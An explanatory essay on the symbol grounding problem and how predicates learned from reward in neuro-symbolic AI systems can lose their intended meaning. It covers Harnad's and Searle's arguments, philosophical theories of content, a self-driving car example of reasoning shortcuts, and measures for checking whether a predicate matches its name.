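# The symbol grounding problem in learned AI systems: why predicates trained only on reward often lose their intended meaning

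## The symbol grounding problem and the terms needed to apply it to machine learning

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a symbol, such as a word or a name in a computer program, comes to be about something in the world. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have debated it since about 1990, mostly in relation to human thought and language. Engineers have since encountered it in AI systems that make decisions by rules people can read, but use a neural network to learn from experience when the words in those rules apply. This raises the question of what the words mean.

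Suppose a program plays a video game in which a character climbs ladders to the top of the screen. One of its rules is "go right if left of the ladder". The rule is readable, but nobody has defined "left of" for the program. Instead, a small neural network takes the coordinates of the character and the ladder and outputs a number, which the program uses as the truth value of "left of". These outputs are random at first. A learning algorithm then gradually adjusts the network to earn more points, using only the game score. After enough games the character climbs ladders reliably, but a good score doesn't show whether the network's output actually tracks whether the character is left of the ladder. Researchers have built agents much like this one for Atari games.

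### Rules, predicates and rewards

In the program, "left of" appears as `left_of(agent, ladder)`. This is a *predicate*, a named property or relation that is true or false of things in a situation, or true to a degree. Its *extension* is the set of cases in which it is true. In the ordinary sense of "left of", the extension of `left_of(agent, ladder)` is every screen on which the character stands further left than the ladder. Two programs can use the same name for predicates with quite different extensions without causing an error in either program.

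A *rule* ties a conclusion to one or more predicates, as in "go right if `left_of(agent, ladder)`". A separate *valuation function*, the small network in the example, determines whether the condition holds. It maps the game state $s$, meaning everything on the screen at one moment, to a truth value $v(s)$ between 0 and 1. At 0.9 the rule strongly favours going right, and at 0.1 it barely does. In a system that learns, this function is the predicate's *grounding*, the link between the name and the things it applies to.

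Researchers call a system *neuro-symbolic* when it uses neural networks to assign truth values to symbols and explicit rules to reason over them. Topan (2022), in *On Symbol Grounding in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a photographed Sudoku puzzle. Some handwritten 4s look like 9s, so recognising them requires learning from examples, which neural networks do well. The rules of Sudoku are exact and fit in a few sentences, so a logic program can apply them. The grounding problem arises when the network's output has to become the symbol "4" that the logic program uses.

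The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A *reward* is a number that the program receives after an action, such as the points for reaching a new floor. The *return* is the total of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward after the next action and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points that arrive on the third step count for 8.1. A *policy* is the function that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In the ladder game, the policy consists of the rules and the valuation functions, and training changes it to increase the average return.

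*Reward-only training* means that the return is the only training signal the predicates get. Nobody tells the program whether the character is left of the ladder on a given screen. The formula for the return doesn't include the *intended meaning* of `left_of`, which is the relation that the people who chose the name had in mind.

### Harnad's argument

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) criticizes the theory, dominant in cognitive science for decades, that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules. He first defines a symbol system as a set of tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, and explicit rules for combining and recombining them. The rules are themselves made of tokens, and they operate only on the shapes of tokens, not on what the tokens stand for. A reader can also interpret the whole system consistently, taking tokens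 to stand for objects and strings of tokens to stand for states of affairs.

The definition requires a system's rules to be written inside it. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it behaves in accordance with a rule (turn on the furnace below 70 degrees) that isn't written anywhere inside it. The game-playing program contains the rule about the ladder, so it meets at least that part of the definition.

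The trouble is that somebody outside the system has to provide the interpretation. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with the Chinese room thought experiment. Suppose a computer answers written questions in Chinese so well that nobody can tell it from a Chinese speaker. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing the computer's job by taking in strings of characters, following rules about their shapes, and returning other strings. His answers would be just as good, but he would understand none of them. Searle concludes that if following the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make the computer understand it either.

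Harnad replaces the Chinese room with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, which explains characters only with more characters. Learning Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would be difficult, though perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have read dead languages with little more to go on. But the cryptologists could draw on a language they already knew and their experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese this way as a *first* language would go from one meaningless string to the next without ever reaching a meaning, even with the whole of Chinese literature available. According to Harnad, a purely symbolic model of the mind is in this position, and any meaning its symbols seem to have is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

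*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Searle and Harnad address different questions. Searle argues that neither symbolic programs nor neural networks will ever have understanding. Harnad asks only how symbols inside a system can mean something. He applies this question to symbolic systems alone and expects it to have an answer.

Defenders of symbolic AI, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world in the right way, for example with cameras. Harnad thinks this leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved, because it doesn't explain what the right way is. In his view, picking out the objects and events that a symbol refers to is a large part of what a mind does, and no one can add that ability afterwards as a peripheral device.

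Two of Harnad's footnotes matter more for machine learning than the main text does. One describes programs that answer questions about a scene sensibly for a while, but then fail to register that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. The programmer had been reading an understanding of telephones into the program's symbols. Harnad calls this the "hermeneutic hall of mirrors", and giving a predicate an English name makes the same mistake easy. The other footnote limits the symbol grounding problem to models of the mind. If a machine does its job, Harnad writes, there is no reason to insist that its symbols mean anything in themselves. That is reasonable for an automated dictionary, but less so when people chose readable rules in order to check what a machine will do.

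### Horse, stripes, zebra

Harnad's solution builds symbols from the bottom up, starting from two abilities. To *discriminate* is to judge whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how much they differ. To *identify* is to give the same name to every input in a class.

Harnad proposes *iconic representations* for discrimination. These are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, and laying one horse-shape over another shows how alike they are. Icons are no use for identification, because there are endlessly many of them and they blend into each other, as horse does into mule and mule into donkey. Identification needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features of the icon that reliably separate members of a category from things they could be confused with. Once these representations ground "horse" and "stripes", the two symbols can be combined to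 define new ones. "Zebra", defined as "horse" and "stripes", inherits its grounding from them, so someone who has never seen a zebra but knows horses and stripes could recognise one on first sight.

Harnad suggests that a neural network could find the right features. The network receives icons together with feedback about their names, and it adjusts its weights until it gets the names right.

This closely resembles the ladder program, with the valuation function in place of the feature detector and the rule in place of the symbol string. But Harnad's network gets feedback on whether "horse" was the correct name for what it was just shown, while the network behind `left_of` gets feedback only on the score. So we can't assume from Harnad's proposal that reward will ground a predicate.

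Under Harnad's test, behaviour fixes the interpretation of a machine's tokens only if the tokens form a symbol system in the full sense and the machine can discriminate, identify and describe *all* the objects and states of affairs that its symbols refer to. Playing one video game well uses a very small part of that ability.

### Meaning with no outside help

Harnad's scheme set the pattern for many later attempts. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight attempts, including Harnad's, and rejected them all. They judged each one by what they call the zero semantical commitment condition, which requires an artificial agent to work out the meanings of its symbols by itself. Its makers may not install meanings in advance, and nobody may supply them from outside. The agent can have cameras, motors, memory and learning algorithms, provided that none of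 these comes with meaning already in it.

Harnad's proposal fails this standard because of its neural network. If the network learns from labelled examples, its categories come from the person who chose the labels. If it groups its inputs without labels, it still depends on biases that a designer built in, and a person has to check afterwards whether the groups make sense. Taddeo and Floridi ask how such a system could determine that a picture of a white horse stands for horses because of its four legs and not because of its whiteness. They find no answer that avoids relying on a person who already knows this.

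Taddeo and Floridi also reject learning from reward as a way to ground symbols. One of the eight proposals used a program, CLARION, that learned by trial and error which actions were rewarded. They object that the programmer had fixed the tasks, goals, rewards and punishments, and so had supplied meaning through the reward. The ladder program would fail for the same reason, since somebody decided that climbing scores points.

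Possibly no solution can meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition. They proposed one in 2007, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, but Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that even this violates the condition and that the problem itself needs rethinking. The condition also excludes what an engineer wants. Someone who names a predicate `left_of` wants it to have a human meaning supplied from outside the system. A thousand screens that a person has labelled "left of" or "not left of" would meet that need but violate the condition. A weaker form of the remark about CLARION still applies here. A reward does carry human intentions about the task into the system, but it needn't carry any about the predicates.

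### Robots that make up their own words

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, shares the worry that a symbol's meaning comes from outside the system, but thinks experiments have resolved it. Steels counts a symbol as grounded when some method, such as a classifier working on camera data, can decide whether the symbol's concept applies to an object. By that definition, the robot Shakey had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. It could carry out a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid. But its designers had worked out by hand how to define "big" and "pyramid" in terms of sensor readings. Supervised learning, where people show a machine examples and counterexamples, doesn't remove the human contribution, because people still choose the examples and the concepts.

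Steels therefore had robots invent their own concepts and words in a guessing game about colours. Two robots look at a set of colour samples. The speaker picks one and looks for a colour category that covers it and none of the others. If it has no such category, it creates one. It then says its word for the category, or makes up a word from random syllables, such as "wabado", if it doesn't have one. The hearer looks up the category it links to that word and points to the sample that fits. If it points to the right one, both robots strengthen the link they used between word and category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used.

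In a population of 20 agents that began with no words or categories, success in the game rose until it was almost total. The agents' colour categories became more similar but never identical. When the agents only practised telling colours apart and never had to talk, they still became good at it, but their categories varied much more from one agent to the next.

Whether this solves the problem depends on how much of the set-up one accepts, since Steels wrote the game's script and decided what counts as success. Taddeo and Floridi had already rejected a closely related game because it shows how robots come to *share* meanings but presupposes that they have some. A later survey, *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, still identified unsolved problems, especially how to get from signs that point to things to symbols that relate to each other.

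This is the classic proposal closest to reward-only training, because the robots learn only from success in the game. They do learn working symbols. "Wabado" may cover a range of blue for which English has no word, but that isn't a failure, because nobody intended it to mean anything in particular. The ladder program starts from an English word, so what it learns can fail to match the word's intended meaning, which can't happen with Steels's robots.

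### The hope that deep learning would ground the symbols

By the mid-2010s, neural networks had become good enough at recognising things that Harnad's division of labour looked feasible to build. In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) proposed an agent in which a deep network turns raw pixels into symbols and a symbolic part uses those symbols to learn which actions to take. Garnelo and colleagues blamed the disappointing record of classical symbolic AI largely on the grounding problem. Its designers had crafted the predicates by hand, so the meanings stayed in the designers' heads, and the predicates couldn't cope with the variety of real images or adapt to a new environment. They wrote that deep learning was already a viable solution wherever labelled data existed, and that progress without labels was rapid.

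Their prototype played a simple game in which the agent, a plus sign, moves around a screen containing circles, worth minus one point each, and in some versions crosses, worth plus one. The system first trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it, on 5,000 randomly generated screens. It used the activity inside that network to pick out objects and sort them into types by similarity, adding a new type whenever an object matched no existing one. It then tracked the objects from frame to frame and recorded their positions relative to one another. Reinforcement learning began only after these symbols were finished, and it used them to learn the game. In a version of the game with randomness, the prototype did far better than a conventional deep network that learned straight from pixels.

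The symbols in this early prototype came from the appearance of the images, not from reward. Its world had only three shapes on a plain background, and objects that looked alike happened to be of the same kind. The types also had no names, so there was no intended meaning for them to match or miss. The prototype shows that learning can connect symbols to a screen, but it isn't evidence about what reward alone does to a named predicate.

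A later case from Sudoku shows how easily one can misjudge where a system's grounding comes from. SATNet, a network component that learns logical constraints, appeared to learn the rules of Sudoku from pictures of puzzles. Critics then found that labels for the individual digits had leaked into its training, and that without them SATNet couldn't connect the pictures to its symbols. Topan got it to work by first grouping the digit images by appearance, so the grounding again came from the images rather than from success at the puzzle. Topan illustrates the machine's difficulty with a thought experiment in which pictures of animals replace the nine digits and the player isn't told how to sort them. The relevant feature could be species, colour or the direction the animal faces. People find digit Sudoku easy to read because they already know to identify digits by shape and ignore the font.

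### Five senses of grounding

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise the symbol grounding problem in a new form. They work on vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of symbols, and they learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether anything inside such a model is about dogs or rainstorms, or only about the word patterns in which "dog" and "rainstorm" occur. They call this the vector grounding problem and illustrate it with a story from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistics of their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both of them itself. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never encountered a coconut, so one might conclude that "coconut" means nothing in its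 messages.

Part of the confusion, they argue, is that "grounding" has at least five uses. Here they are with the ladder program's predicate as the example:

| Sense of grounding | What the symbol is tied to | For `left_of` |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Things and properties in the world | The actual arrangement of character and ladder |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations in the same system | A stored image of a character standing beside a ladder |
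| Relational | Other symbols | The fact that `left_of(x, y)` excludes `left_of(y, x)` |
| Communicative | An understanding between speakers | Designer and user agreeing whether "left of" includes touching |
| Epistemic | Entries in a store of knowledge | A database that lists facts about positions |

Only the referential sense of grounding bears on whether a system's states are about the world independently of human interpreters. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this point to criticize Harnad, whose icons and feature detectors they classify as sensorimotor grounding. Linking the symbol "horse" to an image inside the same system connects one representation to another, but leaves unexplained what makes the image about a horse.

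The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding, taken from philosophical theories of what a detector represents. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and the system's history must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful. It argues that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies, because human writing is shaped by the world its writers live in, which gives a text-trained model an indirect link to that world. Developers then train chatbots further to give accurate answers, and this favours internal states that track how things are. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the referential sense of grounding is the one that matters but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

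The ladder program is an easier case than a chatbot. Its valuation function receives the coordinates directly, and training shaped it because its output helped earn points. If the two conditions for reference are correct, the function very probably refers to *something* on the screen.

### Connected to the world, and connected to what people meant

In a 2026 post about their paper for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that artificial systems have contents that don't match human concepts, because a model may track features that matter for reward or control without dividing up the world as people do. They mention this last, as a topic for further thought, but it is the main issue for anyone who has to read an agent's rules and rely on them.

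The discussion so far has mixed the question of whether a symbol is connected to the world at all with the question of whether it is connected to what its human users meant by it. The dictionary and octopus examples concern the first question, as does most of the dispute over whether the problem is solved. A learned valuation function is connected to the world more or less by construction, since its output depends on what is on the screen, but the symbol may still not mean what its users intended.

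In the ladder game, suppose the ladder is always to the right on odd floors and to the left on even ones. As long as the character never walks past a ladder, a network that outputs 1 on odd floors and 0 on even floors will trigger "go right" on the same screens as a network that compares the horizontal positions of the character and the ladder. Both networks respond to the game and earn the same points, but the first has only learned to tell which floor the character is on.

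Taddeo and Floridi describe a similar case with a real robot, Kismet, an expressive robotic head at MIT. A trainer taught Kismet the word "green" by showing it a green object, hiding the object, and bringing it back when Kismet made a sound like the word. They doubt that Kismet learned a colour word, and think "green" became something like a proper name for that one object, as a black dog might be called Blackie. The training could not separate the two meanings, because the trainer would have brought the object back whichever one Kismet had learned.

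People can also apply a word to the wrong thing, as Harnad shows with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People might have first given the name "gold" to a shiny yellow metal that later turned out to be fool's gold. Harnad says "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out, and better information would lead them to the real thing. But this correction works because people were trying to pick out gold and would care to learn that they had missed. Under reward-only training, a network is adjusted just to earn more points. If its `left_of` predicate tracks something other than being to the left, nothing in the training will correct it until the mistake lowers the score. The predicate's name doesn't help, because the training never uses it. If `left_of` were renamed `p17` throughout the program, the character would climb the same ladders in the same way.

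## What it takes for a learned predicate to mean what its name says

A car with a dashboard camera has to decide from each image whether to stop or go. A neural network judges whether `red_light` and `pedestrian` are true, and the car stops if either is true and goes otherwise. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, simplified from a real collection of dashcam images, to introduce *reasoning shortcuts*, which are wrong assignments of meaning to concepts that still give correct answers under the rules. The network in the example learns from the correct action for each image. Rewarding it for each correct action would allow the same shortcuts, because neither signal depends on which of the two reasons for stopping was present.

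Suppose training ends with a `red_light` that fires (its value goes close to 1) at red lights and also at pedestrians, and a `pedestrian` that never fires at all:

| On the road | Learned `red_light` | Learned `pedestrian` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | false | false | go |
| Red light | true | false | stop |
| Pedestrian | true | false | stop |
| Both | true | false | stop |

All four decisions are correct, so driving under this rule will never reveal the mistake. But the explanations are sometimes wrong. When someone steps into a road with no traffic light in sight, the car stops and records `red_light` as the reason. An engineer who reads "I stopped for a red light" after a safe stop has little reason to doubt the explanation.

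Now the manufacturer puts the same network in an ambulance and adds a rule that the ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if `pedestrian` is false. A person is standing in the road. `red_light` is true, but the new rule overrides it, and `pedestrian` is false as usual, so the ambulance drives toward the person. The new rule is sensible, and the network works as it did before. If `pedestrian` were true when a person was in the road, as it should be, the ambulance would stop even with the faulty `red_light`.

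Formal verification has the same problem. Engineers can use software to prove that a system always stops when `pedestrian` is true. The proof would succeed for this car, but it wouldn't guarantee that the car stops for people.

As Marconato and colleagues point out, none of this matters to someone who only wants correct decisions under the original rule. But anyone who reads the explanations, reuses the network or relies on the proof needs to know what the learned `red_light` means, and it plainly doesn't mean "red light". It is harder to say what it does mean. Philosophers of mind have worked since the 1970s on the very similar problem of what makes a brain state about one thing and not another.

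### What makes the predicate fire

A theory of meaning has to allow for error. The simplest theory, that a symbol means whatever causes it, instead makes the cause of every error part of the symbol's meaning. A dog can cause the thought "dog", but so can a fox at dusk. The second case should count as a mistake, but under this theory the symbol means "dog or fox", so the thought is correct. In 1984 the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form, the *disjunction problem* (a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it).

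The car has the same problem. Both red lights and pedestrians make its `red_light` predicate fire, so on the simple causal account the predicate means "red light or pedestrian" and has never fired in error.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews several attempts to separate the causes that fix a symbol's meaning from its other causes. One counts only causes that operate under normal conditions, which excludes the fox at dusk but not the pedestrians who trigger the car's `red_light` predicate in broad daylight.

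Another proposal, from the philosopher Fred Dretske, is that a learning period fixes the meaning. A teacher trains someone to use a symbol for dogs, and if anything else triggers the symbol after training, that is an error. Fodor replied that if the student had met a fox the day before training ended, the fox would have triggered the symbol too, so we could just as well say that the student learned "dog or fox". We can insist on "dog" only by appealing to what the teacher had in mind, which a theory of where meaning comes from can't take for granted. The problem is worse for the car than for Fodor's student, because the car's training images did contain pedestrians, `red_light` fired at them, and the resulting stops counted as correct.

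Fodor's own, more ambitious solution is *asymmetric dependence*. Foxes set off the dog symbol only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but if people got better at recognising foxes and foxes stopped setting it off, dogs still would. So the symbol means dog, and applying it to a fox is a mistake.

Applied to the car, Fodor's theory distinguishes between networks whose records look the same. Suppose all the pedestrians in the images wear red coats, and one network fires at them because the coats resemble lamps. If it lost its sensitivity to lamps, it would also stop firing at coats, but if it learned to tell coats from lamps, it would still fire at lamps. Its `red_light` therefore arguably means red light, and it is wrong when it fires at people. A second network has one set of weights that responds to lamps and another that responds to human shapes, both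 feeding the same output. Each set works without the other, so nothing singles out red lights as the basic cause.

Critics of the theory object that an electrode could set off the dog symbol whether or not dogs do. Similarly, an engineer could set a network's output to 1 by hand. If that counts as a cause, the engineer's intervention doesn't depend on red lights in either network, and strictly speaking neither `red_light` means anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on any way to pick out the right causes without assuming some meaning in advance. Still, asymmetric dependence is useful in practice, because you learn more about a predicate from knowing what would happen if one of its causes were removed than from a list of the occasions on which it fired.

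### What training selected the predicate for

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because animals have hearts as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Dretske and another philosopher, Ruth Millikan, built theories of meaning on this idea in the 1980s. They hold that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that it can misrepresent because it can fail at that function. The function comes from a history of selection, either by evolution or, in some versions, by learning. The two conditions that Coelho Mollo and Millière set for language models belong to this family of theories.

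The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Dretske's version, in which a state *indicates* a condition if, in the right circumstances, the condition holds with probability one whenever the state occurs. The state comes to represent the condition when learning or evolution recruits it to cause some movement because it indicates that condition. Something close to this happens in a trained network, where `red_light` gains influence over the brakes because it fired when stopping was correct. But probability one is a strict standard for a neural network. If `red_light` fired at even a few shop signs during training, it arguably didn't indicate red lights or pedestrians.

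Millikan's theory is less strict. She looks at the *consumer* of a state, the system that uses it, and asks what had to be true when using the state helped the consumer. The state needs to have matched the world only often enough for the consumer to benefit.

The standard test case is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly. Fodor objected that if flies and small dark moving things always coincide where frogs live, then selection for snapping at one is equally selection for snapping at the other, so nothing settles what the frog's detector means. Defenders replied that selection can separate properties that occur together. Hearts pump and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so only pumping is the heart's function. This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties helped the frog survive. The detector responded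 to small dark movement, and that response got the frog fed.

Millikan argues that the detector means frog food, since the prey-catching system benefited only when there was food where the frog snapped. Karen Neander argues that it means something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye can't respond to nutritional value and so evolution can't have selected it for doing that. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga reports a consensus that no proposed solution is convincing.

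Paul Pietroski's invented animal, the kimu, sharpens the disagreement. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, and climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spread only for that reason. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red, since a kimu would run happily into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts that on her theory it represents something like "fewer snorf this way".

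The car's `red_light` raises the same choice. Its consumer is the stopping rule, and stopping was rewarded whenever the car had to stop, so on Millikan's theory the predicate means "must stop". Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the same kind of content to monkeys' alarm calls, which he takes to be true when the listeners' response would be appropriate. On Neander's theory, `red_light` instead means "red light or pedestrian", or the shapes and colours by which the network detects them. The "must stop" reading also explains why the ambulance is dangerous, since its new rule amounts to ignoring, in an emergency, the signal that it must stop.

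Both theories give the predicate a meaning other than "red light", but one that it can still misapply. Firing at a red balloon, for example, would be an error under either theory. So reward can give a predicate meaning in a sense that serious theories of content accept, though that meaning can differ from the intended one. However, philosophers disagree about which processes besides evolution count as selection, and someone who admits only natural selection would deny that training gives a network's states any such meaning.

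It may seem more natural to say that the car has a red-light detector that is wrong about pedestrians every time. Causal and selection-based theories have trouble allowing for such consistent error, which Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, counts as a major consideration against them. If objects turn out to have no colours, for example, our colour experiences are all wrong in the same way, and a good theory should at least leave that possibility open. In the car's case, the standard of correctness comes from the engineers, who chose the name `red_light` and had red lights in mind. The theories still help us work out what the predicate tracks, which we can then compare with the intended meaning to decide whether the predicate is at fault.

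### The predicate's place in the rules

A symbol might also get its meaning from how it is used, that is, from what follows from it and what rules it out. This account suits predicates in a program, because their use is written down. In the car's only rule, however, `red_light` and `pedestrian` have the same use. Either is enough for stopping, and swapping them leaves the rule logically equivalent. If meaning is only use, the two predicates mean the same thing, roughly "a sufficient reason to stop".

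This account gets better with more rules, because enough of them might leave very few meanings that fit a predicate's use. Suppose the engineers add that `red_light` and `green_light` are never true together. If `green_light` works properly, `red_light` can no longer fire for a pedestrian crossing while the light is green. The ambulance rule would also separate the two predicates if it applied during training, since confusing them would cause mistakes.

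But rules connect symbols only to other symbols, so rules alone have the same problem as Harnad's dictionary. Something has to link at least some of the predicates to the road. A description of a predicate's use also covers everything the predicate actually does, including its mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about causal roles in general, noting that if a thing's role is whatever it is disposed to do, it can't fail to perform that role.

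### Turning the knobs

An engineer can find out whether a predicate matches its name without deciding between these theories. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) treats this as a question about communication between a machine and a particular person. The person has a set of named concepts, and the machine has a set of learned ones. The machine's concepts are interpretable if the person can transfer the names to them without changing what the names mean.

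They describe the transfer as a game with knobs. Each knob controls one feature of the world, such as whether there is a red light. The person turns one knob at a time and watches how the machine's concepts respond. If a concept responds only to the red-light knob, the name "red light" fits it. A driving simulator can provide these knobs directly. With photographs, an engineer can approximate them by adding or removing a light or a person.

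For each machine concept $M_j$, the formal version requires

$$M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j)$$

Here $G_{\pi(j)}$ is the one feature of the world that $M_j$ tracks, $\mu_j$ is the function that turns this feature into the concept's value, and $N_j$ is random noise. There are two conditions. First, changing any other feature while $G_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed must not affect $M_j$, and every feature the person has a name for must have at least one concept that tracks it. Second, increasing $G_{\pi(j)}$ must always move the average value of $M_j$ in the same direction, so that the person can follow what is happening.

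The learned `red_light` fails the first condition because adding a pedestrian to a scene with no red light changes its output from 0 to 1. The paper uses an existing measure to quantify such failures. Suppose that pedestrians appear in one scene out of ten. With the red light set to "off", the predicate fires in 10% of scenes, but it fires in 100% if a pedestrian is added to every scene, a gap of 0.9. With the red light set to "on", the predicate always fires, so the gap is 0. If half of all scenes have a red light, the average gap is 0.45, whereas a correctly grounded `red_light` would score 0.

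The second condition excludes concepts that track a single feature in a way nobody could follow. A learned `distance` might read 0.3 at ten metres, 0.9 at eleven and 0.1 at twelve. It depends only on distance, but a person watching it would never work out what it was for.

A concept can meet both conditions and still have the wrong name. If `red_light` tracked pedestrians perfectly and `pedestrian` tracked red lights perfectly, each would still respond to exactly one factor. A `red_light` that was true exactly when there was no red light would also pass, because it would always respond in the same direction. Passing the test shows that a concept has a meaning a person can find, but an engineer must still compare that meaning with the label.

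Whether a predicate means what its name says also depends on who is using it. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. Labels collected from strangers can have the same problem, since two people may use one word for different things. People also expect some concepts to change together. Someone who knows that hot metal glows expects its colour to change with its temperature, and would be suspicious of a "temperature" concept if changing it left the machine's "colour" concept unchanged.

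### Putting a number on the match

The easiest check is to have people label some ordinary images and compare their answers with the predicate's. The share that match is the predicate's *concept accuracy*. Suppose people label 1,000 images: 600 with neither a red light nor a pedestrian, 300 with only a red light, 80 with only a pedestrian and 20 with both. The car makes the right decision in all 1,000. `red_light` is wrong in the 80 images that show only a pedestrian, so its concept accuracy is 92%. `pedestrian` never fires, so it is wrong in the 100 images that contain a pedestrian, and its concept accuracy is 90%.

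Ninety percent is a flattering figure for a detector that has never detected anything. The *F1 score* corrects for this by combining two fractions. *Precision* is the share of firings that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true cases that the predicate catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

`red_light` fires 400 times, 320 of them correctly, and misses no red light. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is about 0.89. `pedestrian` has a recall of 0 and, by the usual convention, an F1 of 0.

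To see what the predicates confuse with what, an engineer can draw up a *confusion matrix*. Each row is a true situation, each column is what the network reports, and each entry is the share of that row's images that end up in that column:

| True situation | Neither | `red_light` only | `pedestrian` only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
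| Pedestrian only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three different situations end up in one column. *Concept collapse* measures this as

$$\text{Cls} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of columns and $p$ is the number that contain anything above zero. Here $m = 4$ and $p = 2$, so collapse is 0.5. The measure is blind to swaps. If the network reported every red light as `pedestrian` and every pedestrian as `red_light`, all four columns would be in use and collapse would be 0, the same as for a perfect system. Concept accuracy does catch the swap, since each predicate would be right only in the 620 images where both things are present or both absent. Collapse is also fragile, because any entry above zero counts. A single image in which `pedestrian` fired alone would lower it from 0.5 to 0.25.

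All these measures need human labels. Without labels, an engineer can train several networks separately until each one drives well, and see whether their predicates agree. Marconato and colleagues explain the reasoning: if the rules and training data allow only one meaning for each predicate, then all networks that solve the task perfectly must report the same concepts. Disagreement therefore shows that the task leaves the meaning open. One way to measure it is the entropy of the average prediction of $r$ networks for an image $x$:

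$$H\left(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j(C \mid x)\right)$$

Suppose four networks receive a pedestrian as input. Two output 1 for `red_light` and two output 0. The average is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible for a yes-or-no concept. If all four output 1 for `green_light`, or all four output 0, its entropy is 0.

Agreement among networks is weaker evidence, because networks with the same design and data can all make the same mistake. A method called bears addresses this by training the networks together and rewarding them for learning different concepts while still solving the task. Five to ten networks are enough in practice. A single network's confidence is not a good substitute, because these systems tend to assign high confidence to badly grounded concepts.

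### Harder tests than ordinary images

A predicate may agree with human labels on familiar images only because of a coincidence in the training set. The ladder program's floor detector would match human labels for `left_of` perfectly until someone built a screen with the character past the ladder. If every red light in a set of photographs hung above a zebra crossing, a predicate that detected zebra crossings could match the labels for `red_light` perfectly. A photograph of a crossing without a light would reveal the error. Choosing unfamiliar cases to test a predicate therefore requires some idea of what else it might be detecting.

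Engineers can test how a predicate is used by changing the rules. The ambulance rule was an accidental test of this kind. To run one deliberately, engineers can write new rules in a simulator that are correct for the intended meanings, then check whether the resulting decisions are also correct. This requires no labels for the predicates, but it can reveal a confusion between concepts only if a new rule treats them differently. For example, a rule requiring the car to sound its horn at either a red light or a pedestrian would not reveal that the two had been confused.

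Engineers can also overwrite a predicate's value and see what the system does next. The ability to do this is one of the main attractions of systems that make decisions using named concepts. Suppose a safety driver in the original car sees a pedestrian and no traffic light, notices that `red_light` is 1, and corrects it to 0. The predicate is now more accurate, but `pedestrian` is also 0, so the car drives on. When correcting a value makes decisions worse, the rest of the system was relying on something other than the intended meaning.

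### Five ways to miss the intended meaning

A predicate that fails these tests may be easy to understand under another name, or it may have no meaning that anyone can state. The failures fall into five kinds, and in practice one predicate may show several:

| Failure | What `red_light` might do | Would a new name fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped | Fire at pedestrians, while `pedestrian` fires at red lights | Yes |
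| Merged | Fire at red lights and at pedestrians | Only the explanation |
| Shifted boundary | Fire at amber lights as well as red | Yes, if someone can state the boundary |
| Mixed with other information | Fire at red lights, a little more strongly on wet roads | Not completely |
| No describable pattern | Fire in scenes with nothing in common that anyone can name | No |

Swaps are simple to repair. An engineer can use a modest set of labelled images to find out what each predicate tracks, then exchange the names. Some researchers do this routinely after training without labels. Marconato and colleagues warn that it works only when the learned concepts are the intended ones in a different order, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

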